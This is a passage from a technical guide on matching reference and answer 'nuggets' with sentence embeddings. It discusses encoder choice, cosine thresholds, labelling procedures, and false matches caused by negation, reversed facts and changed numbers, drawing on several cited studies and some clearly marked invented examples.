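Some encoders expect a prefix in front of each text. E5-large was trained on texts that begin with "query: " or "passage: ", and its Hugging Face page says that results get worse without these prefixes. For document search, "query: " goes before the question and "passage: " before each document. For comparing two texts of the same kind, such as nuggets, the page recommends "query: " on both sides. According to BGE's Hugging Face documentation, only a short query that searches for long passages needs an instruction in front, so nuggets need none. The MiniLM program adds no prefix. Code written for one encoder may therefore run without errors on another and still produce poorer similarities.

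Some encoders put the most important information in the first part of the vector, so that developers can drop the rest to save space. Superlinked notes that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 doesn't do this and that its embeddings always have 384 numbers. Dropping numbers changes the cosine. For example, the vectors $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$ have a cosine of 0.96, but keeping only the first number of each raises it to 1. A shortened embedding also no longer has length 1, so the software must rescale it before using the dot product as the cosine. An evaluator who shortens vectors should treat the result as a new encoder with its own threshold.

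Length limits seldom affect nuggets but often affect whole answers. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces (words or parts of words), according to Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2* page, and its training program cut texts at 128 tokens. E5-large stops at 512 tokens. A ten-word nugget is far below these limits, but MiniLM would cut off the end of a 400-word answer, so the last paragraph would not affect the embedding. Some software cuts the text without a warning because a configuration file gives MiniLM's limit as 512.

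The encoder also has to suit the language. Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page labels the model as English, and E5-large supports only English. The multilingual E5 models cover roughly 100 languages but do worse on those with little training text, as Superlinked points out. Restating nuggets in English, as the RAGTIME track does, helps if the answer nuggets are also in English.

Schmidt and colleagues made one of the few comparisons of encoders for matching facts, using German administrative documents. They tried four ways of turning facts into vectors: SBERT, a family of sentence encoders; TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight; CLIP, which learns from images and their captions; and FlagEmbedding, the project behind BGE. SBERT's matches were consistently closest to those people made. This supports using a sentence encoder over counting words, but it is weaker evidence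 for choosing SBERT over FlagEmbedding, because Schmidt and colleagues give no figures for the comparison and don't say which version of each they used or whether each had its own threshold. A shared threshold would put an encoder with high cosines at a disadvantage.

### Medical and other specialist vocabulary

Specialist texts often use several names for the same thing. A reference nugget may use the term "myocardial infarction" where the answer uses "heart attack", and the encoder must have learned that the two mean the same thing. Bartles and colleagues manually linked the medical concepts in their reference nuggets to the Unified Medical Language System, a database that assigns one identifier to all the names of a concept, but their matching formula uses only the MiniLM embeddings. An evaluator could use such identifiers to replace synonyms with one standard name on both lists before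 computing the embeddings.

An encoder trained on medical texts might recognize more synonyms, but neither Bartles and colleagues nor the medical benchmark described below tested one. Training on the right subject isn't enough, because many specialist language models have learned only to fill in missing words, and their embeddings are poorly suited to cosine similarity. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) tested four Turkish models of this type and found that random pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.78 in one model and between 0.92 and 0.98 in the other three. According to the Hugging Face page for BGE, developers who continue this kind of training on their own texts must then train on pairs before computing similarities.

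Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, provide the best evidence on how well MiniLM separates right from wrong medical answers. They gave 12 language models 2,576 exam questions without the answer choices and collected 30,912 answers. A large language model (LLM) judge compared each answer with the key and decided whether it was correct. A veterinarian checked 50 of the verdicts and agreed with 49. Separately, Nananukul and Kejriwal used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compute the cosine similarity between each answer and its key.

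| Texts compared | Judged correct | Judged incorrect | AUC, embeddings | AUC, shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with answer keys (3.4 words on average) | 0.695 | 0.284 | 0.871 | 0.835 |
| Rewritten questions with originals (82 words on average) | 0.571 | 0.431 | 0.734 | 0.631 |

The second row comes from another test, in which the models saw only the answer choices and had to work out the question. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text the judge accepted has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen one it rejected, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Among the short answers, the rejected one has the higher similarity about 13% of the time. Embeddings did only slightly better than word overlap on the short answers. They led by more on the long texts, although both methods did worse there.

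### Why a gap between averages isn't enough

The average similarities, 0.695 for correct answers and 0.284 for incorrect ones, don't show how much the two groups overlap, so they don't show how well a threshold would separate them. Suppose four correct answers have similarities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.35, and four incorrect ones have 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02. The averages are 0.695 and 0.28, almost the same as in the study. The correct answer has the higher similarity in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so the AUC is 0.875, also close to the study's.

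A threshold of 0.7 classifies only five of these eight answers correctly. It rejects the correct answers at 0.50 and 0.35 and accepts the incorrect one at 0.80. Lowering it to 0.3 classifies seven correctly, which is the most any threshold can achieve because one incorrect answer scores higher than two correct ones. The study's average of 0.695 also suggests that 0.7 would be strict for such short answers, since roughly half of the correct ones fall below it unless the similarities are very unevenly spread around the average.

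Nananukul and Kejriwal compared each answer with a single key. Matching two lists creates more chances for error, because 20 reference nuggets and 30 answer nuggets form 600 pairs. If each nugget has at most one true partner, at least 580 of those pairs are wrong. If 1% of the wrong pairs reach θ, one answer has about six possible false matches, though the one-to-one rule will block some of them.

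### Testing how much the choice matters

The published comparisons give no clear winner for nuggets. Even those from 2026 rely largely on older encoders: all-MiniLM-L6-v2 dates from 2021, E5 from 2022 and BGE 1.5 from 2023. An evaluator can find out whether the choice affects the conclusions by scoring the same answers more than once:

1. Pick two or three encoders from different families, and write down their exact versions and prefixes. For specialist texts, include one trained on pairs from that field if it exists.
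2. Keep the nuggets, the matching rule and the formulas the same throughout.
3. Set a separate threshold for each encoder, using the same sample of pairs that people have marked as matching or not.
4. Score every answer with each encoder, and report each system's precision, recall and F1.
5. Report Kendall's τ between the rankings of the systems, and name any systems that change places.
6. Count the matches that only one encoder makes, and read a sample of them.

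The invented results below are average F1 scores for four systems.

| System | MiniLM, θ = 0.70 | E5, θ = 0.90 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.62 | 0.66 | +0.04 |
| X | 0.58 | 0.60 | +0.02 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.61 | +0.06 |
| Z | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 |

Of the six pairs that four systems form, five are in the same order with both encoders and one is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. W comes first and Z last with both encoders, but the order of X and Y depends on the encoder, so the evaluator shouldn't claim that X or Y is better. The general rise of a few hundredths in the scores matters only when comparing them with results from another encoder.

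Step 6 is necessary because scores can agree even when the matches differ, as they did for the program and the human reader in the leaf example. Before seeing how the systems rank, the evaluator should also choose the main encoder by how well it does on the pairs people marked, so that nobody can pick an encoder because it favours a particular system.

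## Setting the similarity threshold

An answer's score depends on θ. In the leaf example, lowering θ from 0.7 to 0.5 allows the pair A1 and R1, whose similarity is 0.55. The greedy rule then finds four matches instead of three, and F1 rises from 6/11 (0.545) to 8/11 (0.727).

| θ | True matches | False matches | F1 of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.93 to 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.182 |
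| 0.91 to 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 0.364 |
| 0.56 to 0.90 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 3 | 1 | 0.727 |

No value of θ gives exactly the three pairs that a reader finds. The false pair, A2 and R2, has the highest similarity, so a threshold high enough to remove it (above 0.95) also removes every true match.

At 0.5 the program finds all three of the reader's pairs and the false one. At 0.7 its F1 equals the reader's, but only because its two errors cancel. An evaluator would therefore choose 0.7 if adjusting θ to match a person's scores, but 0.5 if adjusting it to match the person's pairs. Matching the pairs is safer because errors that cancel in one set of answers may not cancel in the next. A developer also needs the right pairs to know which facts an answer missed.

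### Judging by eye and fitting to human matches

Bartles and colleagues chose 0.7 by inspecting ten sets of nuggets. Questions average 12.45 reference nuggets each, so ten sets contain about 125, enough to notice a badly wrong threshold. But they call 0.7 optimal in a footnote without giving error counts or results for other values, so a reader can't tell whether 0.65 would have done as well. They then used 0.7 for 17 language models and 12 kinds of prompt. How closely the nuggets match the human wording probably varies across those combinations, and ten sets can't represent them all.

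*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares cosines from the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with human similarity ratings of ordinary sentence pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine between 0.5 and 0.6 had a median rating of 0.42, which corresponds to sharing some details without being equivalent. Between 0.6 and 0.7 the median was 0.60, which corresponds to being roughly equivalent but differing in important information. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore just above the range where a typical pair still differs in something important, which makes it a reasonable first guess for this encoder. However, the medians give little information about the unusual pairs that cause most of the errors.

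Schmidt and colleagues chose the threshold whose results deviated least from manual matching. They don't give its value or say whether they measured the deviation in pairs or in overall scores. In the leaf example, measuring it in pairs would favour 0.5, while measuring it in overall scores would favour 0.7.

Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, set a better example for fitting a threshold that other researchers can check. They needed to decide whether a hypothesis that a language model had extracted from a paper was the right one. They rated extractions from held-out data against the correct hypothesis as an exact match, mostly similar, partially similar or different, and counted the top two ratings as correct. They then tried every threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.01 and kept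 the one with the highest F1. That threshold was 0.89 for the Gemini embeddings they used.

If Koneru and colleagues had counted "partially similar" as correct, the best threshold would probably have been lower. Their method also has a small mismatch, because they rated whole extractions but later applied the threshold to single sentences. For nuggets, the equivalent mistake would be to fit θ on sentences and then use it on the shorter facts split from them.

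A fitted threshold also needs testing on new subjects. Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *From Arguments to Key Points*, matched arguments on 28 controversial topics to short key points written by an expert debater. They rotated the topics, testing each threshold on seven that had not been used to choose it. With cosines of averaged embeddings from BERT, a 2018 language model, the best threshold from the other topics gave a precision of 0.319 and a recall of 0.550. Sentence encoders trained on pairs should do better, but the result shows that a well-chosen threshold helps little when too many wrong pairs rank near the top by similarity.

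They also compared rules for using the threshold, this time with a BERT model they had trained to score pairs of arguments and key points. Accepting every pair above the threshold gave an F1 of 0.684. Accepting only the best key point for each argument, if it was above the threshold, gave 0.713, because precision rose from 0.685 to 0.772 while recall fell only from 0.688 to 0.665. The second rule rejects some false pairs that score above the threshold. Evaluators should therefore test θ with the matching rule they will use for scoring, since a value that suits one-to-one matching may be too low when every pair above it is accepted.

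### Match rates in bands of similarity

An evaluator can first measure how often pairs match at each level of similarity, instead of looking for one best threshold. Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) did this in *GOODPOINT* for comments on research papers, to determine when two reviewers had raised the same point and when a language model had raised a point that reviewers had also made.

They divided pairs of comments from 40 papers into seven bands by cosine similarity. From each band they drew 20 pairs of human comments and 20 pairs of one human and one model comment, which gave 140 pairs of each kind. Three people with research experience labelled every pair, and the majority decided the final label.

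| Similarity | Matches, two human comments | Matches, human and model comments |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 (three bands) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.65 and above | 75% | 65% |

Mun and colleagues dropped the similarity bands in which fewer than 10% of pairs matched, which set the cut-off at 0.55 for two human comments and 0.45 for a human and a model comment. They used these cut-offs only to remove unlikely pairs before a language model judged the rest. Even in the highest band, a quarter of the human pairs and about a third of the mixed pairs did not match, so relying on similarity alone would have led to many mistakes.

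The two columns suggest that a threshold can depend on who wrote the texts. Between 0.55 and 0.65, 13 of the 20 human pairs matched but only 8 of the 20 mixed pairs. With so few pairs the difference could be chance, but it is a good reason to fit θ on the kind of pairs it will be used for. In most nugget evaluations, each pair has one nugget from a person's list and one from a model's answer. The small sample also makes the cut-offs uncertain. The band from 0.45 to 0.55 was kept because of a 10% rate, which is two pairs out of 20, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

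Drawing the same number from each band makes sure that people see enough similar pairs, but it gives a false picture of the whole. Among the mixed pairs that passed the filter, 75.3% were between 0.45 and 0.55, 21.0% were between 0.55 and 0.65, and only 3.8% were higher. A plain average of the three match rates is 38%. Weighting each rate by the real size of its band gives

$$0.753\times0.10+0.210\times0.40+0.038\times0.65\approx0.18$$

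so only about 18% of the pairs that passed the filter were likely to be matches. The same calculation shows what would happen if similarity had the final word:

| Cut-off for mixed pairs | Accepted pairs that match | Matches kept, of those at 0.45 or above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 18% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 44% | 59% |
| 0.65 | 65% | 13% |

These estimates are rough because each rate comes from 20 pairs. Still, no cut-off in the table comes close to accepting most matches and few non-matches.

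### Choosing how many true matches to miss

An evaluator can also set the threshold by deciding how many true matches they are willing to lose. Passonneau, Chen and colleagues (2013) did this in *Automated Pyramid Scoring of Summaries using Distributional Semantics* for one of the early automatic pyramid scorers, which was meant to grade community college students' summaries of an elementary physics text. The reference was a pyramid of weighted content units from summaries by master's students in education. One of the researchers marked by hand 204 places in 20 student summaries where a student had expressed one of these units.

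The 204 marked units then supplied the thresholds:

1. The software computed the similarity between the student's words and the content unit for each of the 204.
2. A kernel density estimate turned the 204 values into a smooth curve. It replaces each value with a small bell-shaped bump and adds the bumps together.
3. The researchers read off the similarities that had 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of the area under the curve below them. A threshold at the 15% point should miss about 15% of the units that a person would mark.

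Without the smoothing, the 5% threshold would be near the tenth-lowest of the 204 values and the 15% threshold near the 31st-lowest. The method lets evaluators compare measures with different scales. In one setting, the 15% threshold was 0.64 for cosine similarity and 0.23 for a measure of overlapping strings. An evaluator could also use the method to compare two encoders.

Passonneau and colleagues tried 45 variants. They measured similarity by shared words, overlapping strings, or the cosine between vectors of 100 numbers. Each content unit came with several phrasings, so the software could use the lowest, average or highest of their similarities to the student's words. They tested each of these nine combinations at five thresholds.

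The best variant used the cosine, the highest similarity and the 15% threshold. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the manual scores (1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship). But its scores were much too high, averaging 49.9 points per summary, compared with about 34 from the person. It also credited many wrong units. Across the five thresholds, variants with the cosine and the highest similarity found 74% of the units that the person had marked, but only 48% of the units they credited were right. Using the average similarity instead gave 75% and 50%.

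Another variant, which used the cosine and the lowest similarity, gave an average of 37.5 points, not significantly different from the person's average. But variants of that kind had an average precision of only 38% and found 61% of the marked units. This variant's total was close to the right one because it credited wrong units in place of right ones, as the program does in the leaf example when θ is 0.7.

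The false matches are unsurprising because the thresholds came only from true matches. The 204 similarities show how many right units a threshold would lose, but not how many wrong ones would pass. There were many wrong candidates because the software considered every run of consecutive words in a sentence. It kept the set of matches with the highest total, which Passonneau and colleagues suspect contributed to the false matches. They also tested the variants on the same 20 summaries that had supplied the thresholds, so the correlation of 0.93 may be somewhat too high.

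Setting the threshold to give a fixed rate of missed matches works well when a later step will remove the false matches. An evaluator who counts matches by similarity alone also has to measure how many wrong pairs pass the threshold.

### Why rare matches call for a higher threshold

The lists that Bartles and colleagues wrote average about twelve nuggets. Comparing twelve reference nuggets with twelve answer nuggets gives 144 pairs, of which at most 12 can be true one-to-one matches. If only 2% of the other 132 pairs reach the threshold θ, an answer has 2 or 3 false candidate matches on average.

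Let π be the share of all pairs that are true matches, $t$ the share of true matches that reach θ, and $f$ the share of wrong pairs that reach it. The share of accepted pairs that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose that the threshold θ accepts 80% of true pairs ($t$) and 2% of wrong pairs ($f$). In a labelled sample with equal numbers of true and wrong pairs, 98% of the accepted pairs are right. With the same encoder and θ, only 78% are right in the full table, where 12 of the 144 pairs are true (π = 12/144).

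The mix of pairs also affects which threshold looks best. The shares in this table are invented. F1 here measures how well the accepted pairs agree with the true ones, not how good an answer is.

| θ | True pairs accepted | Wrong pairs accepted | F1 with 72 true and 72 wrong pairs | F1 with 12 true and 132 wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 2% | 0.88 | 0.79 |
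| 0.8 | 60% | 0.5% | 0.75 | 0.73 |

On the real mix of pairs, a threshold of 0.7 is better than 0.6, because each additional percentage point of wrong pairs that pass the threshold adds more than one false candidate per answer. An evaluator who labelled a balanced sample would choose 0.6.

False candidates inflate the scores of weak answers most. With the same $t$ and $f$, an answer that states all 12 facts has about 9.6 true candidates and 2.6 false ones, a total close to the correct 12. An answer that states only three has about 2.4 true candidates and 2.8 false ones, so it can appear to cover five. The one-to-one rule will reject some false candidates, but a low θ still narrows the score gap between good and bad systems.

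### Labelling pairs and fixing θ

The following procedure combines the bands of Mun and colleagues with the search of Koneru and colleagues and the separate test topics of Bar-Haim and colleagues:

1. Divide the questions into a fitting set and a test set. If possible, use answers from different systems in each, so that the test set has new writers as well as new subjects.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair in the fitting set, using the final splitter and encoder. Sort the pairs into bands 0.05 or 0.1 wide, and write down how many each band holds.
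3. Draw pairs at random from every band, with extra pairs from the bands where matches and non-matches mix.
4. Have two people label each pair independently, without seeing the similarity. A third person settles disagreements.
5. Weight each label by the size of its band. If a band holds 3,000 pairs and people labelled 30 of them, each label counts as 100 pairs.
6. Sweep θ in steps of 0.01. At each step, compute the share of accepted pairs that are right, the share of true pairs accepted, and the F1 of the two.
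7. Choose θ by a rule written down in advance, such as the highest F1, and fix it before scoring any system.
8. Run the complete matcher once on test answers that people have matched in full, and compare both the pairs and the scores.
9. Publish the curve from step 6 and the labelled pairs. Report the systems' scores at θ and at 0.05 on either side.

The labels used to set the threshold have to come from the same kind of nuggets that the evaluator will score. Tacheny found that curves fitted to one set of rated sentence pairs gave values that were too low for most pairs in two other sets, whose raters had judged relatedness under different instructions. A threshold taken from a general similarity benchmark can be wrong in the same way.

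Labellers will disagree about some pairs. In the study by Bar-Haim and colleagues, the average Cohen's kappa was 0.5, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They removed pairs that divided the annotators, meaning that more than 15% but fewer than 60% had called the pair a match. This gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier than a real evaluation, which includes doubtful pairs. An evaluator should keep such pairs and report how often the two labellers disagreed.

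The final step shows whether the ranking depends on the exact value of θ. If two systems swap ranks when θ changes from 0.65 to 0.75, for example, the scores can't show which is better.

### How many pairs to label

For a share $p$ measured on $N$ independent pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If the program and the labellers agree on 80% of 200 randomly drawn pairs, the margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/200}$, or about 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. The real margin is wider because pairs from the same question tend to be similar. Weighting the bands can widen it further, because a few labels may stand for thousands of pairs. Recalculating the agreement rate on repeated random samples of whole questions gives a more realistic range.

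Overall agreement can be misleading when matches are rare. A program that rejected all 144 pairs in the earlier example would agree with people on 132 of them, or 92%, but miss all 12 matches. Reporting false matches and missed matches separately is more useful.

The rate of accepting wrong pairs is the harder one to measure. Suppose people label 100 wrong pairs and two of them reach θ. The estimated rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 7%. For an answer with 132 wrong pairs, that range is about one to nine false candidates. Most of the extra labels should therefore go to wrong pairs just above and below the likely threshold, where lowering θ slightly would admit many more of them.

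### One threshold for every nugget

Using a single θ assumes that all nuggets need the same similarity to match. Research on semantic caches gives reason to doubt this. These caches reuse a language model's stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports that a system called vCache showed that right and wrong candidates overlap heavily in similarity, and that the best threshold varies widely between stored items. For nuggets, the best threshold also shifts with the number of words the two nuggets being compared share.

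vCache learns a separate threshold for each stored question. As Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, describe it, the system needs six observations of an item before it will reuse the answer, and two of those are artificial starting values. Bartles and colleagues have 498 reference nuggets, so even four labelled pairs for each would come to almost 2,000 labels, and four is very few for fitting a threshold. The work might be worthwhile for a reference list that many systems will face over several years, but hardly for a single comparison.

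With two thresholds, only the pairs that fall between them need checking. Xin and Abouelseoud accept a stored answer without a check when the similarity is at least 0.97, reject it below a lower limit that they varied between 0.80 and 0.95, and send everything in between to a second model. An evaluator could treat nuggets the same way, setting the limits from the labelled pairs and having a person or a model check the middle. In the leaf example, limits of 0.5 and 0.93 would send A1–R1, A3–R3, A4–R4 and A2–R1 for checking, and a careful checker would accept the first three. The program would still accept A2–R2 unchecked, because this method treats very similar pairs as safe to accept.

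## Facts wrongly counted as matches

The most similar pair in the leaf example, A2 and R2, is a false match because one nugget is about longer days and the other is about shorter days. The similarities in that example are invented, but real encoders also produce false matches like this one. Reversing a fact usually changes fewer words than rephrasing it does.

### Why a reversal can outscore a paraphrase

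Jaccard overlap measures shared wording by dividing the number of distinct words that two sentences share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. A2 and R2 share six of eight words, an overlap of 0.75. A1 and R1 state the same fact but share only one of twelve words, "in", an overlap of 0.08.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured nearly the same gap in a set of short instructions and hypotheses. Naturally written reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original sentence, while full rewrites that kept its meaning had about 0.06. An embedding reflects both wording and meaning, so a difference in wording this large can determine which pair has the higher cosine.

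Facts that differ by a single word with the opposite meaning can also be wrongly matched. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* that encoders learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and opposites tend to appear in the same surroundings. "Longer" and "shorter" both occur next to "days", so replacing one with the other may barely change the embedding.

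*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 encoders on sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an altered version with a different meaning. One set contains "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", "The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake". The encoder should place the first two closest together, although the last two contain the same words.

They used two collections of paraphrases, one that kept most of the original words and one that kept far fewer. The encoder all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a larger model from the same family as the one Bartles and colleagues used, scored 0.92 on the first collection and 0.56 on the second, where 1 is perfect. The best encoder, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.95 and 0.80. The same software altered the sentences in both collections, so the scores probably fell mostly because paraphrases are harder to recognize when they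 share fewer words with the original.

### Kinds of false match

The table gives an invented pair of nuggets for each kind.

| Kind | Reference nugget | Answer nugget that could match it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Chlorophyll breaks down in autumn. | Chlorophyll does not break down in autumn. |
| Reversed direction | Shorter days trigger the breakdown of chlorophyll. | Longer days trigger the breakdown of chlorophyll. |
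| Changed number or unit | The colours last about two weeks. | The colours last about two months. |
| Swapped entity | Anthocyanins make leaves red. | Carotenoids make leaves red. |
| Weakened or strengthened claim | Drought may make leaves fall early. | Drought always makes leaves fall early. |
| Cause for association | Cold nights are associated with redder leaves. | Cold nights make leaves redder. |
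| Different fact, same topic | Carotenoids make leaves yellow and orange. | Carotenoids protect leaves from strong light. |

The match in the last row is false even if both nuggets are true, because the answer gets credit for a fact it doesn't contain.

Li, Michail and colleagues measured how often an altered sentence was at least as similar to the original as the true paraphrase was. The averages over all the encoders were:

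| Change | Altered sentence at least as similar |
|---|---|
| A word replaced with its opposite | 31.0% |
| Negation | 29.2% |
| Two roles swapped, as with the tiger and the snake | 20.8% |
| A detail removed | 10.3% |
| A word replaced with a broader term | 8.7% |

The last two rates may not apply to ordinary nuggets. The researchers kept only altered sentences that a classifier judged, with over 90% confidence, to contradict the original, and removing a detail seldom produces a contradiction. The rates also describe rankings. An altered sentence can rank below the paraphrase in similarity and still reach the threshold θ, so a matcher could accept more altered sentences than the table suggests.

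**Negation.** Long sentences make negation harder to detect. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence of more than 40 words about research grants and a near-copy with two extra words have a similarity of 0.96 with the encoder SONAR. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negated sentences with lightly altered ones. Some encoders correctly place the negated sentences further from the original, while others place them closer, and the difference becomes harder to detect as sentences get longer. Splitting answers into short nuggets should therefore help, because "not" is a larger part of a six-word sentence than of a forty-word one.

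**Reversals and hedged claims.** Truong and colleagues compared three sentences with "Global warming is real", using all-mpnet-base-v2 and a version they had trained further on negated and hedged sentences.

| Sentence | Original encoder | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is a hoax. | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| There is no doubt that global warming is real. | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| A sentence saying that the evidence is too weak to support the claim | 0.72 | 0.58 |

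With the original encoder, a threshold of 0.7 accepts all three sentences, and a threshold of 0.8 accepts only the one that contradicts the claim. After the training, a threshold of 0.7 accepts only the correct one. But the training also lowered the encoder's average over 56 general datasets from 58.8 to 57.1, and its score on sentence similarity from 80.3 to 77.5. It may also make false matches between a sentence and its hedged version more common, because it treated pairs such as "I will go" and "I will probably go" as belonging together. An evaluator who needs to distinguish "causes" from "may cause" should test that separately.

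**Numbers.** Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer says Alice owns 20% and the wrong one says she owns 5%. Across 13 encoders and several number formats, the encoders placed the right answer closer to the question only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MiniLM-L6, the encoder Bartles and colleagues used, got 50.6% on the basic version. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%. The best result for any format was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8.

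This test is harder than nugget matching in one way, because the encoder has to reflect that 20 is more than 15, while a matcher only needs different numbers to lower the similarity enough to prevent a match. Still, the result gives little reason to trust embeddings to distinguish blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110, which Deng and colleagues give as an example of a difference that matters to a patient.

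**Different facts on one topic.** Lists of effects or symptoms produce many nuggets with the same opening words. In Bartles and colleagues' example, Llama 3.3 wrote "Runx2 mutation can cause bone deformities" and "Runx2 mutation can cause other dental problems". If the answer contains both facts, one-to-one matching usually pairs them correctly, because each nugget is most similar to the one that states the same fact. If the answer instead leaves out the bone deformities and names an effect that isn't on the list, the reference nugget about bone deformities and the answer's nugget about the unlisted effect are both unmatched, and the greedy rule will match them if their similarity reaches θ.

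### What one false match does to the scores

A false match adds one to the number of matches, so it raises precision by $1/n$, recall by $1/m$ and F1 by $2/(m+n)$. Without the false match of A2 with R2, the leaf answer would have two matches, giving a precision of 2/6, a recall of 2/5 and an F1 of 0.364. The false match raises these scores to 3/6, 3/5 and 0.545.

A system's developer could then respond to the score in the wrong way. The table shows what happens if they edit A2, with θ set to 0.7. In the third row, the corrected nugget is "Chlorophyll decays when there is less daylight", and its similarity to R2, invented for this example, is 0.6.

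| Version of A2 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it is, with "longer days" | 3/6 | 3/5 | 0.545 |
| Corrected to "shorter days" | 3/6 | 3/5 | 0.545 |
| Corrected in different words | 2/6 | 2/5 | 0.364 |
| Deleted | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0.400 |

When a false statement is counted as a match, correcting it doesn't raise the score, and deleting it or correcting it in new words lowers the score. The false match raises both precision and recall, although people might expect false statements to lower precision.

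How much this matters depends on where the nuggets come from. Bartles and colleagues describe no check for negations or numbers, but their best results come from models that were given the reference answer and so were unlikely to reverse its facts. A system that answers from memory or from search results can make any of the mistakes in the table of false matches.

### Separating wording from meaning

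If reversals in a test share more words with the original than paraphrases do, the results can't show whether the encoder missed the change in meaning or simply gave too much weight to the wording. Frias built a test that varies the two separately. Each starting sentence has four kinds of variant, shown here for R2:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Shorter days set off the breakdown of chlorophyll. | As daylight dwindles, the green pigment decays. |
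| Opposite meaning | Longer days trigger the breakdown of chlorophyll. | As daylight grows, the green pigment decays. |

The real test has 80 pairs built from 20 starting sentences. Half the pairs are about whether two hypotheses are the same, and half are about whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Frias ran the test on nine configurations of seven encoders and compared each pair only with pairs that had similar word overlap.

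The results are AUROC (AUC) values, which here give the probability that a pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine than a pair with opposite meanings. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every opposite pair ranks higher. With word overlap held fixed, the nine configurations ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. Frias found that the same cosines separated close wording from distant wording much more reliably than they separated meanings, with values from 0.975 to 1.000.

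No single threshold suited both kinds of wording. The best thresholds for close and distant wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the configuration and task, with a median difference of 0.26. Suppose the best threshold is 0.90 for close wording and 0.64 for distant wording. A θ of 0.7 would then accept closely worded reversals with similarities between 0.7 and 0.9, and reject distantly worded paraphrases with similarities between 0.64 and 0.7.

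Adjusting the threshold for word overlap may work for one set of writers but not another, because people and models vary in how many words they keep when they rephrase something. Frias fitted a formula that combined cosine similarity and Jaccard overlap, then tested it on two other sets of texts. Its accuracy was 0.750 on one set but 0.533 on the other, where 0.5 is chance.

Frias also tested an answer grader from LlamaIndex, a library for building applications with language models. The grader compares a whole answer with a reference answer and, by default, accepts it if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8. It accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often, so its verdicts were weak evidence of whether an answer was right. The wrong answers came from test texts that deliberately include close reversals,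 so ordinary answers would probably produce fewer errors.

Another comparison in the audit used two sets of instructions with 56 altered versions that broke the meaning and 15 rewrites that kept it. With the one encoder tested, the altered versions had cosines from 0.832 to 0.9997, and the faithful rewrites had cosines from 0.869 to 0.993. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in one instruction left a cosine of 0.9608. Negation was not the worst case:

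| Change | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |

Here the faithful rewrites and the altered versions differed in word overlap, so these values mix the effects of wording and meaning.

The audit is small, with only ten pairs in the main test for each combination of task, meaning and wording. One person labelled all the pairs. Most results for a single level of overlap could be due to chance. One model generated the texts, which were mainly short software and clinical instructions, so results may differ for nuggets from encyclopedic answers.

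### Are the encoders as bad as they look?

Frias argues that many tests make encoders look worse than they are. When reversals and paraphrases had the same high overlap with the original, the two strongest encoder configurations reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Using only the closely worded reversals and distantly worded paraphrases from the main test gave an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest. Seen alone, this second result could wrongly suggest that embeddings can't represent opposites at all.

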